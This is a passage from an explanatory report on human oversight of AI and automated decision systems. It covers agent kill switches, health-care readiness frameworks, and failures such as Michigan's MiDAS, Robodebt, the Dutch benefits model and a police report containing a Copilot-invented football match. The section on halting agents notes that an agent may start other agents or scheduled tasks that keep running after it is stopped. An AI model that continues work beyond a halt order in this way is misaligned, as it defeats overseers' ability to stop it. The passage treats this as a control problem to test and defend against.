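If manual work is too slow, the hospital can plan to return to the previous software version, keep using the tool for patients the fault doesn't affect, or have another hospital read some scans. It also has to decide in advance what evidence it needs before switching the tool back on. Otherwise, managers facing a long queue may restart it before anyone has found the cause.

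A deployer should also practice for a shutdown it did not choose. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes US bills that would affect access to AI systems, including one from July 2026 that would require developers to restrict, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. A hospital or bank that depends on such a system could lose it with little warning. The drill is similar, except that it omits the first two intervals and staff have no say in the timing.

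### Revoking an AI agent's access

Halting quickly matters more with AI agents, because an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. If a bank's agent changes 20 customer records a minute, a halt that takes ten minutes allows 200 more changes. Closing the agent's window may not stop its work, since it may have started other agents or scheduled tasks that run later.

To stop the agent completely, the bank has to end its process, cancel its queued tasks and revoke the passwords, keys and login sessions that give it access to other systems. Some sessions may remain valid for a while after the bank cancels the password. If the agent uses an employee's account, the bank has to choose between leaving the agent's access open and locking out the employee. Giving each agent its own account avoids this problem and makes its actions easier to find in the logs.

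In a technology blog post, *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tests several ways to stop agents, including a stop control outside the agent, a spending limit, a pause until a person approves the next step, and a control that interrupts repeated loops. Hemingway also recommends that controls "fail closed", so that an agent stops if it can't reach them. These are one practitioner's experiments, so they offer useful designs to try but weak evidence that the controls would work in a large organization.

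A bank can test its controls by giving an agent 500 invented customer records to update and ordering a halt after the first 100. It then counts how many records change after the order and tries each of the agent's old keys. If any still works, the bank has not finished revoking the agent's access.

Staff also have to check what the agent left half done. An agent that stops in the middle of a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into another. For such tasks the bank may prefer to let the agent complete or reverse its current step before pausing, and to stop it immediately if it doesn't pause. The drill should include both methods, and staff should use the logs to restore the test records to their original state.

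## Readiness frameworks in health care

Planted-error tests and shutdown drills need an AI tool that staff already use, or at least a training copy of one. A hospital that has not yet bought the tool can instead use a *readiness framework*, a checklist or scored scale for judging whether an organization is prepared to adopt AI. Dozens of these frameworks exist for health care.

### From a hospital to a score

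The simplest frameworks consist of a few statements. The Public Health Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment* (2026) has six. A small team discusses each one, considers the available evidence and agrees on a score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is that the organization monitors its use of AI and the implementation of its AI policy. A hospital that counts how many staff use a tool each week could give itself a 5 for this without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

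Other frameworks produce a list of gaps. *Advancing infection prevention and control through artificial intelligence* presents a checklist of 41 items in six groups, including governance, data quality and workflow. The items are based on problems that recurred in 100 studies. An infection-control team rates each item for maturity and priority, so important items on which the hospital has made little progress go to the top of the list. This is more useful to a manager than a single number because it identifies what to fix. The manager still has to decide whether the hospital can start using AI before closing all the gaps.

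Health care has so many frameworks for several reasons. Mistakes can kill patients, and the work varies so much that a framework for reading scans is of little use to a care home. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026), ethical guidelines for health AI set out principles such as fairness and transparency but generally give no practical guidance on how to achieve them. Governance frameworks are meant to fill that gap, but people in a particular specialty may find them too general. *Readiness Assessment for AI in Nursing Care Projects* (2026) describes a search of 4,748 records that found only seven publications with criteria or models for AI readiness. They contained 74 attributes of readiness, but none dealt specifically with nursing care settings.

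### HAIRA's domains and levels

The Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA) is a five-level scale based on a review of earlier frameworks. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2024) first presented it in a preprint, *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance*, which covered 22 frameworks. The revised version, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026), gives the number of frameworks as 35 in its abstract, but its results section and main table contain 29.

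The researchers sorted the recommendations in these documents into seven domains:

- organizational structure: who selects and evaluates AI tools
- problem formulation: what clinical problem the tool should solve
- external algorithm evaluation: whether it works beyond the population its developers used
- algorithm development: how the developers designed and trained it
- model evaluation: whether it works on the hospital's own patients
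- deployment and integration: how it fits into daily work, including user training
- monitoring and maintenance: whether it keeps working after launch.

Of the 29 documents, 17 covered monitoring but only six covered external evaluation.

Each domain has a description for each of the five levels. At Level 1 ("Initial/Ad Hoc"), a hospital has no formal structure for governing AI and relies heavily on its suppliers. At Level 2 ("Defined"), it has a basic committee of clinical and IT staff and written criteria for choosing products. Level 3 ("Established") is the target for community and regional health systems, which should be able to validate tools independently and check them for bias. Level 4 ("Advanced") is for major academic medical centers that have an executive in charge of AI and do substantial AI development themselves. Level 5 ("Leading") is for institutions that set standards for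 others.

A hospital determines its level by going through the domains one at a time, starting with Level 1, and marking each requirement as present or absent.

### Monitoring from level 1 to level 5

The monitoring domain is closest to what this section's two example hospitals would need for their head-scan tool. The right-hand column gives illustrations, not HAIRA's wording.

| Level | Monitoring requirement | What it could mean for the head-scan tool |
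|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactive monitoring based on user reports | Someone investigates when a radiologist complains |
| 2 | Regular performance reviews with basic metrics | A committee looks at the tool's detection rate every quarter |
| 3 | Proactive monitoring with defined metrics and intervention thresholds | The safety team investigates whenever the share of flagged scans passes a set figure |
| 4 | Real-time monitoring with automated alerts and interventions | Software alerts the team the same day and can suspend the tool |
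| 5 | Predictive monitoring with advanced analytics | The team estimates how a new scanner will affect the tool before installing it |

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for errors that nobody notices. A hospital at Level 1 would be unaware of the cases its AI missed, as Michigan's nurses were with the sepsis model. A hospital at Level 2 could find those cases if its basic metrics included patients' later diagnoses. At Level 3, the hospital must also decide in advance which results require action, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss a month of poor results.

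The gain from Level 4 is less certain. Software can count flagged scans in real time, but it can't count missed bleeds until someone makes the correct diagnosis, perhaps days later. Level 5 is the vaguest because it has no standard for how accurate the predictions should be.

None of the five monitoring requirements covers the people who oversee the tool. A hospital could reach Level 4 without finding out how many of the tool's errors its radiologists catch. HAIRA comes closest to observing staff at Level 5, where Hussein and colleagues mention usability studies that track users' cursors and eye movements. They describe these studies as a way to gather evidence about the tool's effectiveness, and they consider Level 5 an aspiration even for top academic health systems. Their summary of earlier recommendations includes measures to abort a tool after major errors, but no time limit for doing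 so.

### The weakest-link rule

HAIRA places a hospital at the highest level whose minimum standard it meets in every domain. A hospital at Level 4 in six domains but at Level 1 in monitoring, because it waits for complaints, is therefore at Level 1 overall. Averaging the seven levels would give about 3.6 and hide the weakness in monitoring. Hussein and colleagues justify the rule by comparison with safety-critical operations, where one missing control can undermine the others.

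The rule is better than an average, but it can also keep a hospital at a low level for the wrong reason. The Level 3 description includes basic internal development of algorithms. Read strictly, this would keep a hospital at Level 2 or below if it buys all its tools, however well it checks them. Hussein and colleagues may not intend this, since their example of qualifying for Level 3 mentions only a named governance body with the power to decide, documented validation that includes patient subgroups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents.

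In the same example, a hospital that has no monitoring remains at Level 2, although the description of Level 2 includes regular performance reviews. The example also links Level 3 with "production deployment", while the main table calls Level 2 the ideal minimum for health systems that already use AI. A hospital deciding whether to start using a tool therefore can't tell which level it needs.

Departments can differ too. Hussein and colleagues expect that radiology might be at Level 4 in a hospital that is otherwise at Level 2, and suggest reporting both. This is sensible, but even a department's score can miss differences between shifts. An assessor who visits radiology on a weekday morning may score a team of specialists and learn little about the one doctor who covers the night.

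### The NHS AI Readiness Project

In England, the AI Readiness Project separates deciding whether to adopt a tool from putting it into use. NHS England and the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned the project, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service describes it in *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* (2026). *Decision-making readiness* is an organization's ability to make an informed choice about a particular AI technology, based on realistic expectations of its benefits and harms in the local setting. *Implementation readiness* is the organization's ability to put the chosen technology into practice safely.

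The distinction is useful because a hospital can make a good decision about a tool without being able to oversee it. If the district hospital decided against the head-scan tool because it had only one untrained doctor at night, that would be a good decision. Under a single readiness score, the hospital would probably still be rated a failure.

The project has produced a separate document for each kind of readiness. The AI Readiness Assurance Framework, which supports decisions, divides possible harms into external, financial, operational, service-outcome and workforce harms. It groups the controls under organizational structure, human capital, problem formulation, adoption and integration, and evaluation and monitoring. The project also treats failing to adopt a useful tool as a potential harm, which matters if patients are waiting days for a scan report.

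The AI Readiness Checklist is for one specific tool. Staff identify the harms it could cause, match them with existing controls, and get practical guidance on filling the gaps. For the head-scan tool, they might list a missed bleed as a harm to service outcomes and a loss of scan-reading skill as a harm to the workforce. If staff have no control to list for the missed bleed, the gap is visible, whereas in an averaged score, a high mark for infrastructure could hide it. But if they list "doctor reviews every scan" as the control, the checklist will look complete even if the night doctor opens only the flagged scans.

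The project team reviewed existing research and interviewed experts, then refined its framework in workshops with professionals and the public. In May 2026 it was still validating both documents through a national survey and interviews with health and social care providers. The University of Birmingham's *AI Readiness Checklist project* page gives the project's end date as 31 December 2026. A survey can establish whether staff find the checklist clear and relevant, but testing whether it makes AI safer would require following hospitals that used it and comparing them with hospitals that did not.

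One NHS trust, George Eliot Hospital, has developed a checklist from problems it met while introducing AI, mainly a tool for detecting fractures and another for prostate MRI scans. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes how researchers turned these problems into requirements that an auditor could check before a launch. The problems are a good source of checklist items because they happened in a working hospital. The test of the checklist was weaker because the researchers applied it retrospectively to the deployments they had used to write it, where it was likely to find the gaps they already knew about. They were assessing only whether the checklist was usable and covered the right subjects. Applying it to a new tool at another hospital before launch would be a stronger test.

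### Schemes with outside pressure

If a hospital rates itself at the wrong HAIRA level, nobody holds it accountable. Some other schemes come from bodies with influence over hospitals or are legally binding.

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The coalition had already drafted a checklist for individual tools, the *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (Coalition for Health AI, 2024). The joint guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, bias, training and confidential reporting of safety events. Hussein and colleagues included it in their review and judged that it covers six of HAIRA's seven domains.

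Reporting safety events could help hospitals find failures too rare for any one of them to recognize. If ten hospitals each report one missed bleed after the same software update, someone who sees all ten reports may notice the pattern. However, the guidance is voluntary, and a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation by ignoring it. When the two organizations published it, they planned to add detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. A certificate based on committee minutes and training records would be structure evidence, as much general management-system certification is.

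The American College of Radiology launched ARCH-AI, a recognition program for radiology departments, in 2024. To be recognized, a department needs a governance group, an inventory of its AI tools, a process for selecting them, security measures, user training and continuing checks on performance. The program's narrow scope is an advantage, because radiology departments have similar tools and can compare results. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, in which departments can compare AI results with radiologists' reports.

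These comparisons have the same weakness as override rates, so the department also needs later diagnoses for a sample of scans where the tool and the radiologist agreed.

In England, health and care organizations that deploy health IT are legally required to meet a standard called DCB0160. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Health Education England's *Appendix A Advanced AI education for specific archetypes* includes both among the AI-related standards that some specialist staff should know. DCB0160 requires the organization to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The organization must also keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

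A hazard log can be more useful to an assessor than a maturity level, because it concerns one system in one organization. For the district hospital's tool, an entry might read "night doctor treats unflagged scan as clear", followed by a rating of the risk and the measure meant to control it. The assessor can then visit at night and see whether the doctor follows that measure. The log's quality depends on the people who write it, though, and they can rate a control as effective without testing it.

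A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. A hospital can check its own compliance by comparing its inventory of AI systems with its safety cases. If 40 systems need a safety case and 28 have a current one, compliance is 70%. The hospital should also check the dates, because a safety case written before a major software update may not describe how the tool behaves now.

### What 19 governance frameworks cover

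Alami and colleagues searched 10,175 records for frameworks on governing AI in health systems and found 19. Eight were for individual organizations, and the others were for local, national or international use.

| Subject | Frameworks that include it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Validation or evaluation of the AI | 18 |
| Data governance | 17 |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 |
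| Identifying the need or problem | 14 |
| Education and training | 14 |
| Fitting the AI into clinical work | 9 |

Fourteen frameworks stress identifying the need, but none of them provides a tool or guideline for doing it. Data security appears in 14 frameworks and data quality in only six, although a secure tool can still give wrong answers if its data is poor.

Only three of the organizational frameworks contain a set of metrics for use after deployment. The metrics Alami and colleagues list are the AI's sensitivity and specificity (how well it identifies people with and without a condition), patient outcomes, reduced burden on staff, and cost efficiency. Two frameworks also recommend monitoring workforce satisfaction, but satisfied staff can still miss errors. The list contains no catch rate, time to halt or test of staff performance. Alami and colleagues were not looking for these measures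 in particular, so a framework may include one that their summary omits, but nothing in their review suggests that such measures are common.

They also rated each framework from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality, such as how transparent its methods were. Fourteen frameworks scored 3 or lower for the methods used to develop them. Seventeen scored 3 or lower for implementability, which includes the resources a hospital would need and the obstacles it would face.

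The ratings themselves illustrate how a total can hide a gap. Alami and colleagues convert the five ratings into a percentage:

overall score = (total − 5) ÷ (35 − 5)

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance received 7, 7, 6, 6 and 2, for a total of 28 and an overall score of 77%. This was the highest of the 19 frameworks, despite the 2 for implementability. A hospital that chose it for its score would get clear, carefully developed recommendations but little help putting them into practice. Alami and colleagues set their quality bands by dividing the frameworks into thirds, so "high quality" means that a framework scored better than most of the others, not that it met a fixed standard.

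### Do scores predict safer use?

Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether governance frameworks improve outcomes. They derived HAIRA's levels from documents and collected no new data, so they could not compare any hospital's level with its later safety record. One framework in their review covered 52 models at Duke University Health System when its developers described it in 2022. This shows that a large health system can run such a process, but not that the process made patients safer.

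Some of HAIRA's requirements also changed between the preprint and the published version. Level 4 originally included prospective randomized studies of AI models, but it now requires prospective studies without mentioning randomization. The new requirement may be more realistic, but a hospital could have moved up a level without changing anything it did. The levels are expert judgments about good governance, and nobody has tested whether higher levels mean less harm.

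Researchers could test a framework by using it to score 40 hospitals and giving each hospital the same planted-error test. If the scores predicted oversight capacity, hospitals with higher scores would tend to catch more of the errors. With 40 hospitals, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Even a strong correlation might arise because rich hospitals can afford both a governance committee and a second radiologist at night.

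Hussein and colleagues recommend randomized trials, which would deal with this problem. For example, researchers could randomly assign half the hospitals to work through the framework this year and the rest next year, then test all of them before the second group starts. They should measure catch rates and time to halt as well as the number of policies each hospital has written, because hospitals will almost certainly write policies if the framework requires them. Such a trial would be difficult because hospitals differ greatly and AI tools change quickly, but researchers could compare the groups without waiting for enough patients to come to harm.

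A score also needs to be roughly the same whoever does the scoring. Two of HAIRA's developers independently coded the documents they reviewed and resolved their differences, but this does not show whether two teams would place the same hospital at the same level. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors visit the same 100 hospitals and each declares 80 of them ready. They agree on 80 hospitals, 70 as ready and ten as not ready. If each had picked 80 hospitals at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 30 hospitals that at least one assessor declared not ready, the other declared 20 ready.

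The Public Health Foundation's procedure has the team agree on each score, which can hide disagreement among its members. Team members could write down their own scores before they talk. If the IT manager gives monitoring a 5 and the night doctor gives it a 2, the hospital should find out why before it settles on a 4, because the doctor may know that nobody reads the fault reports.

### Can small hospitals meet the requirements?

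Hussein and colleagues developed HAIRA because most comprehensive frameworks assume the resources of a large academic center. They note that many regional and community health systems have no in-house data scientists and that some outsource much of their IT. Yet HAIRA lists a data science team, an enterprise data warehouse, dedicated AI staff and research capabilities for Level 3, the target for those same systems. The district hospital is unlikely to have all of these. Independent US hospitals already lag well behind those in larger systems in checking their AI tools locally.

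The district hospital's difficulty is partly money, but it also sees so few brain bleeds that, even with Level 4 software, it could need months to notice if the tool's miss rate rose from 5% to 20%. It could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, but under a framework that scores each hospital alone, it would get no credit for this unless the rules allow shared monitoring to count.

Reviews also take up staff time. *AI healthcare governance framework*, a template for health services with different levels of digital capacity, suggests reviewing high-risk tools three, six and 12 months after launch and then every year. A hospital that launched nine such tools together would need to complete 27 reviews in the first year to follow this schedule. The template also lists events that should trigger an extra review, including a drop in accuracy, a major update and complaints from users.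 Extra reviews are important because a tool's output can change between scheduled ones, as when sepsis alerts doubled in three weeks at the start of the pandemic.

### The case for structure and tiers

Defenders of readiness frameworks can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that structure has to come first. A hospital can't measure its radiologists' catch rate if nobody has the job of organizing the test, and it can't time a shutdown if it has no list of the tools it uses. On this view, a low score is informative even if a high one isn't. A hospital with no logs, no inventory and nobody who can switch the tool off almost certainly can't oversee it. This is a good argument for using frameworks to find hospitals that aren't ready. It is less convincing for very small organizations, since a clinic with one attentive doctor and one simple tool may oversee it well without a committee.

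*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capacity to govern AI develops as staff deal with practical problems, which challenges the idea that a hospital can complete its preparations beforehand. The paper draws on 18 months of introducing AI at a large hospital in Hebei, China, including a system that questioned patients before consultations and recorded more than 24,000 completed interactions. At one point the hospital suspended one of its AI-supported pathways because it was unclear who had the authority to update it. A checklist could have included that question, but people often don't see that responsibility is unclear until they need a decision.

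This account comes from one hospital's own staff, and their figures measure how much people used the system, not whether it was safe. Tian and colleagues still want hospitals to prepare by specifying who is accountable before they use AI on patients. Their account is a reason to repeat a readiness assessment after launch, when staff know where the arrangements failed.

Tiered recommendations can help poorer hospitals start overseeing AI. The *AI healthcare governance framework* recommends a dedicated AI committee only for hospitals with mature digital systems. Hospitals with less capacity can give the job to an existing committee, and those with very little can divide it among the people already responsible for clinical safety, IT and legal matters, with one coordinator to follow up. In its example, a hospital with limited capacity considers a tool for sorting emergency patients and finds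 that nobody has tested it for fairness. The coordinator gets outside advice, and the hospital either goes ahead with safeguards or waits.

But a brain bleed is as dangerous to a patient in a poor hospital as in a rich one. If a lower tier means fewer checks on the same tool, patients will have the least protection in the hospitals with the fewest staff to notice a mistake. Under the template, hospitals with limited capacity should concentrate on uses that are lower in risk or critical to their operations, which partly avoids this problem. Critical uses are still difficult, because a hospital with a single doctor at night may have the greatest need for the head-scan tool and the least ability to oversee it. Such a hospital could use the tool to move suspicious scans up the queue, still require the doctor to read every scan, and arrange for a larger hospital to check a sample of the unflagged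 ones the next morning.

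## Oversight failures in public agencies

A readiness score is a prediction, and researchers have rarely compared such scores with what happened later. An inquiry into a failure instead starts with the people who were harmed and works back to what the overseers could see and do. Some of the best-documented cases come from public agencies, because courts, auditors and parliaments can make agencies hand over records.

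Two of the most damaging systems, in Michigan and Australia, followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. They are still relevant to AI oversight because they too needed people to catch wrong outputs before they reached the public.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that looked for mismatches between what benefit claimants and their employers had reported. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, and if they didn't, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even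 if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The software then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and if the person didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not establish. Failure to answer the agency's questionnaires was poor evidence of it, because some cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology, and people had moved. Kristen Mendyk no longer lived at the address where the agency sent her questionnaires. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. The agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and pay.

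The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and examiners make them. Under CSG's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. The agency instead let the software decide many cases alone and sent others to staff. It later re-examined both groups of cases, which allows an unusual comparison. The figures are from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

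| | Resolved by computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Findings with human involvement were about half as likely to be wrong, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the investigators removed half the errors. The agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so they may have received cases with better evidence. The review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The table therefore omits people whom investigators cleared, so nobody can use it to calculate the share of errors that investigators caught.

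Some of the human involvement was also limited. Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they could make the same mistakes. An agency witness who examined Mendyk's file thought an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the system's log labeled stages that occurred within seconds of each other "batch", meaning they were automatic.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why the agency reversed findings that had involved staff. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. A man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job would seem to have earned $500 a week during the eight weeks he claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. An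 investigator who followed the agency's policy would have confirmed such a finding, so more investigators or more time per case would have made little difference. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which a more persistent investigator might have done at the start.

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal does not mean that the person owed nothing. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it, and the University of Michigan (2024) repeats it as the system's error rate.

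Signs of trouble appeared long before either review. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average. A lawyer for claimants noticed the increase, and Michigan Public (2015) reported it. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to an audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The fivefold jump should have triggered an investigation, although neither number proves that the findings were wrong, because better software can also catch more fraud. When the agency looked at about 8,500 appealed cases, it confirmed fraud in only 8% of those it had finished reviewing, Metro Times reported.

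Re-examining ten randomly chosen automated findings would have revealed the problem within weeks. If 85% of all findings were wrong, the chance of finding fewer than five wrong among the ten would have been about one in 700. The reviewer would have had to contact the claimants and apply the legal test for fraud, because running the same cases through the logic trees would have shown no errors.

The agency turned off automated fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after they began. Refunds of more than $20.8 million were under way in 2017, but claimants did not receive a separate $20 million settlement until 2024. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches a computer has identified. The Sixth Circuit ruled in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the agency's supervisors did not have to pay damages because the claimants had not shown that the procedures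 violated clearly established law.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, but it wrongly calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Before the scheme began in 2016, when the income people reported each fortnight didn't match the annual income in their tax records, welfare agency staff usually tried to get payslips or ask the employer. Under Robodebt, the agency left recipients to explain the difference online. If they didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights they had worked for an employer and calculated a debt from the result.

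The new process removed the step that took the most staff time and was most likely to reveal a mistake. The agency had handled about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, but at the height of the scheme it was starting work on about 20,000 a week. It could not have kept the old checks at that volume without many times more staff, and the government had counted on savings.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal went ahead without a change in the law. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers that the agency was taking money from people who didn't owe it. She had the knowledge to recognize the error but no power to stop the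 scheme.

Tribunal decisions did not stop the agency from using averaging either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average was not enough to prove a debt. Other rulings against the agency followed, and it generally accepted each result for the person who had appealed but continued to use averaging on everyone else. It did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's next level, where decisions were public, so most people with the same kind of debt never heard of them. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and officials left the draft unfinished.

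An individual right of appeal is therefore a weak substitute for monitoring, because it corrects only one output at a time. The agency could have counted how often the tribunal rejected a debt based on averaging, and set a number of rejections that would require a legal review. But the legal advice of 2014 already contained the essential fact, so better statistics might not have changed what senior officials did. They needed a rule that sent serious legal doubts to someone who did not depend on the scheme's success.

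The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful and while a test case was before the Federal Court. By then, more than three years had passed since the online system began, and almost five since the first legal warning. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

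The earlier bank example divided an incident into five intervals, starting with the time from failure to detection. That interval doesn't apply to Robodebt, because lawyers had identified the fault before the first debt notice went out. Nearly all the delay came between detection and the decision to stop. An assessor who tested only whether staff could recognize a bad debt might have rated the agency well.

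### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money later. From 2013, the benefits office used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model was trained on past applications, so it was closer to modern AI than MiDAS or Robodebt.

Officials at the office reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model did not give them the reason for a high score. They knew only that the model had rated the application as risky, so they could not check whether the reason for the rating was a good one.

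The way the office applied the law made this worse. Parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. An official who searched a file without knowing what was supposed to be wrong with it could often find such a defect, which would then seem to confirm the score. An official who knew that the score depended partly on nationality would have seen the file differently. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing of personal data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

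The model caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childminding agency, and the benefits office then demanded full repayment. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The benefits office had received an internal legal warning, as in Australia. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, concluded that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her advice became public only in 2020, after years of work by the parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament.

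The model was used for about seven years. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament in 2021 that the model had been out of use since July 2020. Later investigators could not fully establish how widely staff had shared its risk scores, partly because nobody had systematically recorded decisions to share them.

A blind comparison could have exposed the weakness much earlier. The office could have mixed 200 high-scoring applications with 200 chosen at random and asked officials to review all 400 without seeing the scores. If they had found serious problems about equally often in both groups, the score would have been casting suspicion on applicants without helping officials find problems. The office could also have broken down the high-scoring group by citizenship to see whether the model singled out foreigners. It could easily have asked a few officials why the computer had flagged the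 file in front of them, and it would have learned that none of them knew.

The wider tax administration has since had trouble with other systems. In March 2025 the government published an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG into the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), a database of tax information about citizens and businesses. The government concluded that the use of RAM had broken privacy and security rules, according to a letter from the regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025)). The regulator had also investigated six comparable systems, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). It then pressed the tax administration for a plan to test the tools it uses to select people for checks, and received one on 1 December 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van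 Aanpak* (2026)).

RAM was a database, and these findings concern data handling more than the judgment of individual overseers. But they suggest that the tax administration was slow to apply the lesson of the benefits affair to its other systems. More than five years after the benefits model went out of use, the administration was still planning tests.

### A football match that never took place

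In the next case, police used a chatbot for a single search. In November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A safety advisory group run by the city council advised Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The force later gave the group a written report to support its position. The report listed a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place.

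The chief inspector of constabulary reported his preliminary findings in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). A member of the force told his inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The force could have checked such claims through its dedicated intelligence structure and the commander responsible for intelligence on the match. But some of the report's material never went through that structure, and the commander took no part in writing the report. The chair of the advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The police had at most eight days to write the report, between the group's meetings on 16 and 24 October. That deadline may have encouraged shortcuts, but the police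 would have needed only about a minute to look up a football result.

The invented match did not cause the original ban, because the police did not mention it in the spoken briefing before the advisory group gave its advice on 16 October. However, the chair had promised to reconsider the matter on 24 October using the written report, so the invented match became part of the evidence for keeping the ban. Cooke also believes the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

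AI was responsible for only one of the eight errors that Cooke lists in the police report, so banning Copilot would have left the other seven. The police also wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The police accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke attributes the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. An officer who expects trouble from a club's supporters is less likely to question a chatbot's account of their last visit.

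People outside the force exposed the failure. On 23 November the Sunday Times reported that Dutch police did not recognize parts of the force's account, and Cooke's inspection and a parliamentary inquiry examined the evidence. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told both that the force had not used AI. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he had blamed a Google search before he corrected himself in a letter to MPs on 14 January, 82 days after the report. Guildford later stepped down, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. The force also suspended its use of Copilot, according to *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings* from the news aggregator Particle.

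Guildford's mistake is perhaps the most useful part of the case for an assessor, because leaders can't oversee AI they don't know their staff are using. General-purpose assistants make such hidden use likely, since an officer can use one that the force never bought, launched or listed in an inventory. The force could have required staff to record a source for every factual claim in the report, and asked someone else to check a sample. It could also test this check by planting a false claim in a draft, as a hospital would plant a missed bleed.

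### The strike on Minab

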